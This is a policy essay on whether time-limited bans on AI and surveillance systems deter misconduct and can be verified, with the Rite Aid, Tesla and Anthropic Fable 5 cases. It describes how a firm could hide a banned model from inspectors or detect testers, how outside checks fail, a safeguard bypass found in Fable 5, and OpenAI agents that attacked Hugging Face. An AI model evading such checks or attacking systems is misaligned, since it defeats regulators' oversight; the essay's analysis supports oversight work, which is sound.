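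US law may make a two-year minimum hard to defend. If relief must prevent future harm rather than punish, as the Supreme Court said in *du Pont*, a firm that has proved its repair after six months can object that the other eighteen serve no preventive purpose. A regulator could answer that management takes longer to test than software. Boeing's and Cruise's problems went beyond software, and a regulator might reasonably want to watch a company report incidents honestly for two years before trusting its evidence. A settlement would avoid the question, because a firm can agree to terms that a court wouldn't impose.

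A firm can prove it has fixed the problem only if there is a test for it. Rite Aid's errors were measurable, so a regulator could have set a maximum rate of false matches, overall and for each racial group, and had an outside laboratory check it before the company used facial recognition again. The order should specify the test at the start. Otherwise, the firm can't plan its repair, and the regulator can tighten or loosen the standard later. The order should also name someone other than the firm to judge the result, and it should set a deadline for that decision so that delay doesn't make the suspension permanent.

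A ban can be lifted in stages. Airlines brought back the 737 MAX one modified aircraft at a time, and Anthropic restored access to its two models in stages, ending on July 1, 2026, as Perez recounts. A retailer could resume using its system in a few stores and expand if the error rate stayed low. A regulator could also keep a further ban in reserve, as the Commerce Department did with ZTE, and impose it if the repair failed. This threat only works if the firm believes the regulator would carry it out.

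## Do time-limited bans deter misconduct?

A ban deters misconduct if firms expect to lose more from it than they would gain by misbehaving. The AI companies banned so far have mostly lost little, because they had already given up the business the bans covered. Better evidence that such penalties can change behavior comes from California, where a threatened suspension probably pushed Tesla to change how it marketed its driver-assistance software, though only after years of delay.

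The threat of a ban can deter a firm from misconduct, and seeing a competitor banned can deter other firms. A ban can also prevent harm by incapacitation, because the firm can't lawfully use the capability while the ban lasts, even if the threat of a ban deters no one.

### The deterrence condition

In the standard economic model, a ban deters a firm when

*p* × *L* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the firm gets caught and banned, *L* is the profit it would lose under the ban, and *G* is what it gains from the misconduct. The gain is usually smaller than the total profit from the technology. A store that uses facial recognition carelessly gains only what it saves on testing, training and good photos, since it could have used the same system carefully.

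Suppose a ban would cost a firm $10 million a year for five years. Money lost later matters less to the firm than money lost now. At a discount rate of 10 percent, with each loss counted at the end of its year, the five losses are worth about $38 million today. If the chance of a ban is 10 percent, the expected cost is about $3.8 million, which is enough to deter misconduct worth $2 million to the firm. Deterring misconduct worth $8 million would require the chance of a ban to be above about 21 percent.

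Raising the chance of a ban deters misconduct more than lengthening the ban does. Doubling the chance to 20 percent doubles the expected cost to $7.6 million. Extending the ban to ten years raises the expected cost only to $6.1 million, because the extra years are far in the future. Those years matter even less to a manager who expects to have left by then.

Delay weakens the threat further. These sums are for a ban that starts right away, but Rite Aid began using facial recognition in 2012 and its ban began in 2024. With a twelve-year delay, the $38 million loss is worth $12 million when the firm starts using the system, and a 10 percent chance of it has an expected cost of $1.2 million. If carelessness saved the firm $1 million a year for the eight years it used the system, those savings were worth $5.3 million at the start, more than four times the expected cost of the ban.

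The loss also depends on the firm's circumstances. In the table, one assumption changes at a time, and the ban is again assumed to start immediately.

| Firm | Loss if banned | Expected cost at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the system for all five years | $38 million | $3.8 million |
| Has stopped, with a one-in-ten chance of starting again | $3.8 million | $0.38 million |
| Will go out of business in two years | $17 million | $1.7 million |
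| Can replace the system for an extra $2 million a year | $7.6 million | $0.76 million |

The replacement in the last row has to be something the ban allows. Rite Aid, for example, could have hired more guards but not bought facial recognition from a new vendor. For a banned supplier such as Clearview, substitutes make the loss bigger, because customers who can easily switch may never come back.

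The model leaves out the legal fees, bad publicity and roughly twenty years of compliance duties that an FTC settlement brings along with a ban. The whole settlement should therefore deter more than the ban alone. Firms also don't know the true chance of a ban, and a widely reported case might make them overestimate it, at least for a while.

### Why the bans so far cost companies little

Rite Aid fit two of the table's cases where a ban is a weak deterrent. It had stopped using facial recognition in 2020, and it was in bankruptcy when the FTC announced the ban. By the table's figures, a firm that has probably stopped using the technology for good and has two years left in business would lose only about $1.7 million if banned, so a 10 percent chance of a ban amounts to an expected loss of $170,000.

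Clearview said in 2020 that it would leave the private market, two years before it accepted the Illinois order. The order took away its option to return, which may have been valuable, but did not close a business it was running at the time. The FTC's deletion order against Cambridge Analytica was likewise a weak threat because the firm was already defunct. General Motors had also discontinued its Smart Driver feature before its five-year ban on sharing drivers' data became final.

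Settlements partly explain this pattern. A company will readily agree to give up something it no longer does, but it has much more reason to fight a ban on a system that earns it $10 million a year. Negotiated bans will therefore tend to cost companies little, and a ban that a court imposed after a trial might be quite different.

When Rite Aid installed its system in 2012, it had no reason to expect a ban, so its case does not show that the threat of one fails to deter. The greater concern is that other companies may since have learned that they could use a system carelessly, switch it off when journalists or lawyers start to investigate, and reasonably expect a later ban to do them little harm.

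A fine based on past profits would counter that strategy better, because the company can't avoid it by stopping. But the FTC generally can't fine a first offender, which may be partly why it uses bans.

Incapacitation works even if companies don't fear the ban, but only if the banned company would otherwise have used the capability. If Rite Aid would have resumed using facial recognition, as the FTC feared, the ban protected its customers until the stores closed. The Illinois order probably prevented more, because many American stores still want to identify shoplifters by their faces, and Clearview could otherwise have gone back to selling to them.

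A ban that costs a company nothing often prevents no harm either, because the company wasn't going to use the technology anyway. The exception is a company with a good substitute. The ban does prevent harm, since the company would otherwise have kept using the harmful system, but the threat of a ban does little to deter it because switching costs little.

### Did other retailers become more cautious?

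If the Rite Aid order deterred other retailers, they should have adopted facial recognition more slowly or used it more carefully. Some survey evidence is consistent with slower adoption. For *The Impact of Retail Theft & Violence Report* (2025), the National Retail Federation surveyed security executives at 70 companies that together make about a quarter of US retail sales. They answered between June and August 2025, a year and a half after the FTC announced the ban. Only 7 percent of the companies had facial recognition fully in operation, or about five companies if all 70 answered the question. Another 2 percent were installing it, 9 percent were testing it and 26 percent were researching it.

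A further 28 percent had researched facial recognition and decided against it, the highest rejection rate for any of the 18 technologies in the survey. The next highest was 19 percent, for body-worn cameras and for gunshot detection. Only 12 percent of companies had rejected license plate readers, which can also help a store recognize repeat offenders, and another 12 percent had them fully in operation.

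Facial recognition clearly puts retailers off, but fear of a ban may not be the reason. The federation asked companies about obstacles to new technology in general, not why they had rejected facial recognition. Half the responses concerned budgets, internal resources or return on investment, and 8 percent concerned the effect on customers. Legal risk was not among the top three answers. Companies that worry about the law may worry more about damages under BIPA than about the FTC.

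Other evidence suggests that the FTC's Rite Aid order didn't stop facial recognition from spreading. Ten months after the order was announced, the Security Industry Association's *A Solution for the Retail Theft Crisis* (2024) counted at least 15 of the top 50 US grocery chains using it. Macy's had used it before the Rite Aid case, according to ABI Research's *Retailers Turn to Advanced Surveillance Solutions as Shoplifting "Crisis" Continues*. In January 2026 the ACLU wrote that Macy's still appeared to be using it in New York, and that Wegmans and the hardware chain Lowe's were using it too. It judged the practice "at a minimum growing."

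In July 2026 the discount chain Grocery Outlet was scanning shoppers' faces at several stores in the San Francisco area, according to KQED's *Grocery Outlet Scans Your Face While You Shop* (2026). California allows this if the store notifies customers. In May 2026 the National Retail Federation's *Balancing privacy and AI legislation with retail safety technology* (2026) listed facial recognition among tools that "have become essential." That claim is hard to reconcile with the 7 percent in the federation's own survey, and it reads more like an argument to legislators than a description of what stores do.

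British chains offer a rough comparison because the FTC has no authority over their British stores. Sainsbury's had live facial recognition in 55 stores by July 2026 and planned to add it to up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). Tesco plans to use a non-live version, which searches for faces after the event, in some 3,000 stores, according to *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a privacy group that opposes the plan. These large, public rollouts suggest that retailers want the technology when they think the law permits it. American chains may be holding back for legal reasons, but the figures for them are too incomplete to test this.

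Public information about retailers' use of facial recognition is patchy because most won't say whether they use it. In 2018 the ACLU asked 20 of the largest American retailers whether they used it on customers, and all but two refused to answer. More recently, the news site Gothamist asked nearly 50 retailers about their New York stores, and most declined to respond. Wegmans's use became public only because New York City requires businesses to post a notice. This secrecy also makes a ban less likely, because a regulator is unlikely to investigate a system that nobody outside the company knows about.

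The number of retailers using facial recognition can't show whether the FTC's order against Rite Aid deterred misuse. The FTC objected only to how Rite Aid used the technology, so a chain that adopted it with good safeguards would count as a success for the order.

Grocery Outlet shows some signs of greater care. Unlike Rite Aid, it tells customers about the system, with a postcard-sized sign on the door and a code that leads to information about opting out. Its supplier, SAFR Guard, keeps records on suspects for up to 12 months rather than indefinitely, and says it immediately deletes the face data of anyone who doesn't match. But California's privacy law is enough to explain the sign, and the supplier's assurances are no evidence of how often the system is wrong. Lee Hepner, a lawyer and critic of the system, told KQED that SAFR Guard builds its database across the retailers using it, so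 one store's mistaken entry could affect a shopper at another chain.

Wegmans says it uses "a multitude of training and safety measures," but it hasn't said what they are. The ACLU asked what share of Wegmans's alerts are false and whether the company knows. Rite Aid couldn't answer those questions, and a retailer that had learned from the FTC's case should be able to.

### California's threat to Tesla

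The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits, filed accusations in November 2023 against Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars. The department objected that Tesla advertised driver-assistance software as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability," although a person still had to supervise the car. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that Tesla had broken state law and proposed suspending both licenses for 30 days.

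The DMV accepted the findings in December 2025 but softened the penalty. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says the agency permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot." If Tesla did nothing, it would lose its dealer license for 30 days. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports that Tesla could comply by dropping the name or confirming that its cars could operate without a person actively monitoring them. Steve Gordon, the agency's director, said it wanted to give the company "one more chance."

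Tesla replied that no customer had come forward to complain. But in January 2026 it ended Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada. On February 17, the California DMV confirmed that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) says the company would therefore keep both licenses.

This threat met the deterrence condition much better than the Rite Aid ban. The penalty was only weeks away and almost certain if Tesla did nothing. It would have stopped sales in Tesla's largest US market, and to avoid it the company only had to drop a product name. A 30-day ban can be a stronger threat than a five-year one when the company depends on the banned business, and Rite Aid had already abandoned what it was banned from doing.

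Tesla's later lawsuit supports this explanation. In a complaint dated February 13, Tesla sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026). It also argued that the agency had no evidence that consumers were actually confused, and that its manuals and marketing repeatedly warned drivers to pay attention, according to Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* (2026). Tesla changed its marketing before the deadline, but it probably still believes the original marketing was acceptable.

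Tesla may also have had commercial reasons. Around the same time, it stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-time payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month. Ending Autopilot as a separate product could have pushed drivers toward the subscription. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, says the switch to subscriptions also distanced the company from its old promise that cars sold with the software would one day drive themselves. The change also applied well beyond California, the only state where the DMV has authority.

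But Tesla kept the old packages in Europe, according to Heise, which suggests that pressure in North America contributed to the change. Some of that pressure came from the courts, where Tesla was fighting a $243 million verdict over a fatal crash. The DMV's deadline probably at least determined when Tesla acted.

The threat did little to deter Tesla in advance. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that the company argued the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and had implicitly approved both by doing nothing. Whether or not that argument holds legally, Tesla used "Autopilot" for more than eleven years before dropping it and never served a suspension. Another company might conclude that it can wait for a deadline and then comply.

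The accusations themselves may have had some effect. Tesla replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its case and well before a judge ruled.

The Tesla case is only loosely comparable to a ban on an AI capability. The suspension would have stopped Tesla from selling cars, a far larger business than the software at issue. That gave the DMV leverage, but it also made the penalty harder to impose, since buyers and employees who had nothing to do with the advertising would have suffered too. The DMV had already declined to carry out the manufacturing suspension. A regulator that threatens a company's main business has to be willing to carry out the threat, and in the ZTE case the Commerce Department wasn't willing for long.

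### How much can so few cases show?

Companies and governments often stop using a harmful system without a ban. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) uses news articles, court documents and other public records to build timelines of 40 campaigns against algorithms in areas such as policing, hiring, health care and public benefits. When the paper was written, 24 of the algorithms had been abandoned in at least one place, some within hours of a problem being discovered and others after years.

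In Arkansas, for example, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that many people with disabilities received through Medicaid, the public health insurance program. The state dropped the algorithm three years later, after lawsuits, press coverage and a court ruling against it. Across the 40 cases, Johnson and colleagues found that regulation was one of several influences, along with how much the public knew about the algorithm and how visible the criticism was. Rite Aid's decision in 2020 is consistent with this finding, since the FTC alleged that the company stopped because it expected bad press.

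The 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate, because the researchers chose well-documented campaigns from different fields and stopped adding cases when they found no new themes. They also suspect that organizations had motives that public sources don't mention, such as pressure from shareholders. The same problem affects any explanation of why Rite Aid, Clearview or Tesla changed course.

Deterrence is even harder to observe because a deterred company does nothing newsworthy. If a retailer read the Rite Aid complaint and canceled its plans for facial recognition, the National Retail Federation's survey would count it only among the 28 percent that had decided against the technology. Two leading bans don't show how many such retailers there are. Both were settlements with companies that had already pulled back, so they do show that a ban can come too late to burden the offender much.

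Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. The federation could ask the companies that rejected facial recognition whether the FTC's order influenced them. Regulators could require stores that use it to publish their false match rates, which would show whether newer systems are more accurate than Rite Aid's and whether stores use them more carefully. Publishing these rates would also make careless stores easier to catch, which would make the threat of a ban more credible.

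## Can anyone check that a banned system is off?

Regulators can check a ban on facial recognition in shops fairly well, because hundreds of employees can see whether the system is in use. A ban on a model running on a company's servers is much harder to check without access to the company's systems. A firm that expects nobody to notice a breach loses little by accepting a ban, so weak checks also reduce deterrence.

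### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

The easiest check is a sworn statement from the firm, like the one WW and Kurbo had to give about deleting children's data. A false statement can lead to prosecution, but only if someone discovers it is false. The person who signs it may also be honestly mistaken, for example if they don't know that an engineer kept a copy.

Certification by a named executive is a little stronger because that person has a reason to ask questions before signing. Rite Aid's chief executive, for example, had to certify compliance every year. But chief executives mostly rely on subordinates to tell them whether the company is complying.

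An outside assessor can ask for evidence that a banned system is off, but the firm usually pays the assessor, and the order may define the job narrowly. Rite Aid's assessors had to examine information security, so they could have reported no problems while a banned camera system was running.

A regulator with access to a firm's records and logs can check for itself whether a banned system is off. Server logs may show which model answered which request, and invoices show who paid for it. Several departments and outside suppliers keep these records, so a firm would struggle to falsify all of them consistently. But logs contain only what the firm chose to record. For example, Rite Aid's employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts from its second system.

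Inspectors who work inside the firm can question staff and notice a project that isn't on any list. They can still miss a system at a site they never visit, and after a few years they may start to adopt the firm's point of view.

### How paper compliance failed at Rite Aid

A 2010 order required Rite Aid to keep records of how it supervised its suppliers, but the FTC alleged that the company assessed many of them orally and had no documents to back up those assessments.

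If a company assesses a supplier by phone and keeps no notes, nobody, including its own executives, can tell whether the call was a thorough interview or a formality. Rite Aid could have truthfully certified that it had assessed these suppliers, but the certificate would not have shown whether customers' data was safe.

The recordkeeping duty gave the FTC a violation it could prove. The FTC could easily show that a file was missing, but it would have struggled to show years later that a supplier's security was poor in 2018. An order should therefore specify the evidence a firm must keep, such as dated test results, and make a missing record a breach in itself.

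Enforcement was slow, though. The alleged breach began by 2017, and the FTC didn't file its complaint until December 2023. On that timetable, a five-year ban could expire before anyone went to court over a breach that began in its first month.

### A camera in a shop and a model on a server

An inspector can't learn much from seeing cameras in a store, because facial recognition can run on footage from ordinary security cameras. But a system like Rite Aid's is useful only if it alerts employees, who then follow people around the store. An inspector can ask those employees about alerts, look at their work phones, or watch what happens when a volunteer whose face is in the database comes in. Former employees and wrongly accused customers may also complain.

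A model is a set of files, so a few engineers can copy it to another data center and then delete the original in front of an inspector. The company can rename the copy and offer it through a subsidiary. Investigators can recognize an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but even slight retraining changes the fingerprint while leaving the model's abilities almost intact. Customers may see only a text box on a website, and they have no reason to complain if the banned system does what they want.

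### Why outsiders can't readily confirm deletion

In *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), Achille, Kearns and two colleagues, who all work for Amazon's cloud AI business, distinguish two kinds of proof a developer can give about removing data from a model. Deterministic proof establishes that the data had no effect on the model, while probabilistic proof establishes that any effect is close to zero.

Retraining the model from scratch without the data proves with certainty that the data has been removed, but it takes a lot of computation for a large model. To reduce that computation, the developer can split the training data into parts in advance, train a separate small model on each and combine their answers. It can then remove data by dropping or retraining only the small models that used it. In one set of image recognition tests, removing an example this way took as little as 0.3 percent of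 the time needed for full retraining, but the combined model made more errors.

Machine unlearning, which adjusts a model after training, can give only probabilistic proof. So can differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example matters much. Its guarantee has an exact form. Suppose an observer tests whether a model used a particular example, and the test wrongly says yes with probability *α*. The chance that the test correctly detects the example is then at most

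*e*^*ε* × *α* + *δ*

where *ε* and *δ* measure how much influence the example may have. With *α* at 5 percent, *ε* at 0.1 and *δ* close to zero, the test detects the example at most 5.5 percent of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm. With *ε* at 2, the limit is about 37 percent, which is a much weaker promise. The guarantee also weakens as the amount of data to be removed grows, so it may be of little use for an order covering thousands of customers' photos.

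Achille and colleagues also separate structural verification from empirical verification. Structural verification relies on how the developer built the model, such as whether it kept each source of data in a separate compartment. Empirical verification tests the finished model for remaining traces of deleted data. An outsider can't do structural verification without seeing the training process, and measurements from outside are hard to interpret. A model may produce something very similar to deleted data without having been trained on it, because the same sentence can be a likely answer to a question. The absence of such answers proves little, since a filter could be hiding them.

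Even a perfect proof about the model an inspector examined can't rule out another copy on a backup drive or with a vendor. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists model deletion, verifying models' properties and verifiable audits among the field's unsolved problems.

### When more inspections are not worth it

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, analyze audits of machine unlearning as a game between an auditor and a company. The company decides how thoroughly to remove people's data. Here *ε* measures how much trace it leaves, and leaving less makes the model perform worse. The auditor decides how many tests to run, *m*. In the main version, neither knows the other's choice in advance. If the auditor uses the best possible tests, the chance of catching the company is

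1 − *e*^(−*mε*)

A company that fails any test pays a fine, *p*, and has to remove the data properly. Each test costs the auditor *c*. The auditor wants thorough removal and also wants fines to exceed the cost of testing. The company can't see how many tests are planned, so the auditor can't influence its choice directly and picks the number that brings in the most money:

*m* = ln(*pε*/*c*) / *ε*

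If *ε* is no more than *c*/*p*, testing isn't worth its cost, so the auditor runs no tests. The table applies these formulas to a fine 20 times the cost of a test. The number of tests is an average, so it can be a fraction.

| Trace left, *ε* | Best number of tests | Chance of catching the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.08 | 5.9 | 38% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

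The auditor tests most when the company cheats a little, because a few tests are enough to catch a company that cheats a lot, and further tests would cost more than they bring in.

When more people ask for deletion, complying does more damage to the model, so the company removes the data less thoroughly. The auditor should respond to additional requests with more tests if fines or requests are low, but with fewer tests if both are high. In simulations with a fine of 20 times the cost of a test, the switch to fewer tests came when people had asked to delete 4.5 percent of the training data. With a fine of 30 times the cost, it came at 3.7 percent.

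The result is about saving the auditor money, but the company complies less in the cases where the auditor tests less. A regulator that cared only about compliance would test more. In the simulations, companies became much more thorough as the fine rose to about twice the cost of a test, but further increases had little effect.

Lin and colleagues make generous assumptions, including that the auditor knows how much unlearning harms the company's model and that the tests are independent of each other, although two tests of the same model would often make the same mistake. They checked the theory on a model that recognizes handwritten digits and has 7,850 parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

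False alarms are another concern. If each test wrongly fails an honest company 5 percent of the time, about 40 percent of honest companies will fail at least one of ten independent tests. Lin and colleagues treat false alarms as negligible in their main analysis, but report that their main conclusions hold when they relax this assumption.

They also find that the auditor does better overall by announcing how many tests it will run, even though the company may then remove data less thoroughly. For a ban, a regulator could announce how often it will inspect but keep the dates and places secret.

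### Testing a service from outside

A regulator can also pose as a customer and see whether the barred function responds. Suppose it handles a share *q* of all requests, and the tester sends *n* requests that are a random sample of what customers send. The chance of finding it at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the function answers 0.1 percent of requests, 1,000 tests have a 63 percent chance of finding it, and 3,000 tests have a 95 percent chance. A computer can send 3,000 requests in an afternoon. If none of them finds the function, it is unlikely to be answering more than 0.1 percent of requests, but it could still be on. On a service with 100 million requests a day, 0.1 percent is 100,000 requests.

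The calculation also assumes that the tester has the same access as everyone else. Suppose a company with 100,000 customers makes the banned function available to only 50 of them. On any other account, *q* is zero, so even a million tests would find nothing.

The regulator would have to sample customers instead of requests. If it examined 3,000 randomly chosen accounts, it would have about a 78 percent chance of including at least one of the 50. But it would need a complete customer list and permission to inspect the accounts, so it would again be relying on the company's records. Clearview is an example of this problem because it sells to government agencies, and an outsider can't simply open an account.

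A company may also learn to recognize testers. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test. A regulator would need accounts that look and behave like those of real customers, and would have to replace them regularly.

### Which model is answering?

If an order bars a particular model, an inspector needs to know which model produced an answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin studied a related problem in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They statistically compared answers from 31 online services that claimed to run Meta's open-weight Llama models with answers from the copies Meta had released, and found detectable differences in 11 of the services. With about ten answers per prompt, their test typically detected an altered model 77 percent of the time.

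The method has two drawbacks for checking a ban. The regulator needs its own copy of the banned model to compare against, and a developer that keeps its model secret would be reluctant to hand one over. The regulator is also looking for a match, but the test detects differences, so if a company retrained the banned model slightly, the test would correctly report that the new model isn't identical.

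*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text are less reliable when a provider substitutes another model for just some requests. Tests work better with the probabilities a model assigned to each word, but many services don't reveal them. An order that bars a function is therefore usually easier to check from outside than one that bars a named model, since the inspector only has to see whether the service performs that function.

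### What a breach costs

The penalty for breaching a ban has to be large enough to offset the chance of escaping detection. In 2025, the maximum civil penalty for violating an FTC order was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A firm that secretly ran a banned system for a year could owe about $19.4 million if the court counted one violation a day. If the system earned the firm $10 million a year, the fine would deter it only if the chance of getting caught was above about 52 percent.

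A court might count each affected customer as a separate violation, which would greatly increase the total. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of an earlier FTC privacy order.

These penalties apply only if the firm's conduct is a breach, and a firm may be able to follow an order's words while defeating its purpose. This is the dispute in *Epic v. Apple*. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Apple over its control of payments in iPhone apps. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. The order didn't mention commissions. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on purchases made through them, compared with its usual 30 percent. Developers also had to pay for payment processing, so most had nothing to gain by using a link.

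In 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. She found that a finance executive had lied under oath about how the company chose the commission. Apple's internal documents were important evidence and revealed what the testimony had hidden.

Apple argues that a company can't obey a rule nobody wrote down. This fits *Armour*, where the Supreme Court insisted on reading a settlement within its "four corners," and it protects firms from judges who later wish they had asked for more. Epic argues that no drafter can anticipate every evasion, so a literal reading rewards whoever finds the first gap. The Supreme Court agreed to take up this question in June 2026.

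If Apple wins, drafters of AI bans will have to be much more careful. A firm barred from "facial recognition" might instead identify shoppers by their gait and clothing. To prevent this, an order could bar any system that identifies individual shoppers from video and require the firm to notify the regulator before launching anything similar.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models in training, talk to staff and check that the company was keeping its safety commitments.

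Part of the case for such access is that testing a finished model can miss problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also couldn't catch a company breaking a ban on its internal use of a model, which no customer would see.

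An evaluator's independence is harder to arrange. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. These conditions still allow a company to pay its own evaluator. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to be its evaluator, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

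In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six researchers with company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove some kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes these terms.

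OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is more limited. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

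Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer mentioned that a banned model was still running, Apollo couldn't tell the public on that basis alone. It may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, though. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

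The US government has supported outside audits without requiring them. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord that provides for independent external auditors and board committees to review their reports. Trump called it "morally binding," according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies later agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

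Embedded evaluations would need major changes before they could police a ban. Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. A five-year ban lasts fifteen times as long as Apollo's visit. The evaluators are also there to study how models behave, not to check whether one is off. And a company that volunteered to admit them can decline to renew the agreement.

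Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop a system. A ban could include such a right from the start. Similarly, the settlement that replaced ZTE's export ban required the company to accept ten years of oversight by a compliance team that the Commerce Department chose.

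## What happened when the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and by midnight the company had switched both off for everyone. This is the closest real case to a ban on a frontier model, although the order had no end date and the government had made no formal finding of misconduct.

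### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations, for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers, which are separate models that detect restricted requests. If someone asked for help with hacking, the classifiers sent the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

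Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get Fable 5 to do some of the cybersecurity work its safeguards were meant to block. The government learned of their report.

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it didn't describe, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models were still up when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

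The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. It didn't order Anthropic to switch the models off, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The only sure way to comply that evening was to cut off all users, including Americans.

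Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could go back to Opus 4.8. This made the order much less severe than a shutdown of the company's whole service would have been.

### What the government said, and what Anthropic disputed

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). The letter didn't explain how they might do so or what they could do with the models. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16.

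Officials told reporters more than they had put in the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass gave users "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official accused Anthropic of recklessness, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Others said the company had failed to "honor" an executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). But that order set up a voluntary program that agencies had until August to design, so Anthropic had nothing to violate yet. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

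Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. The company said thousands of hours of testing before the release had not produced a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible today, so Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

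Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also demonstrated how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. This is good evidence that the demonstration itself wasn't alarming, but weaker evidence about the bypass, which a more skilled user might have used to unlock something worse. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has published nothing to contradict its findings.

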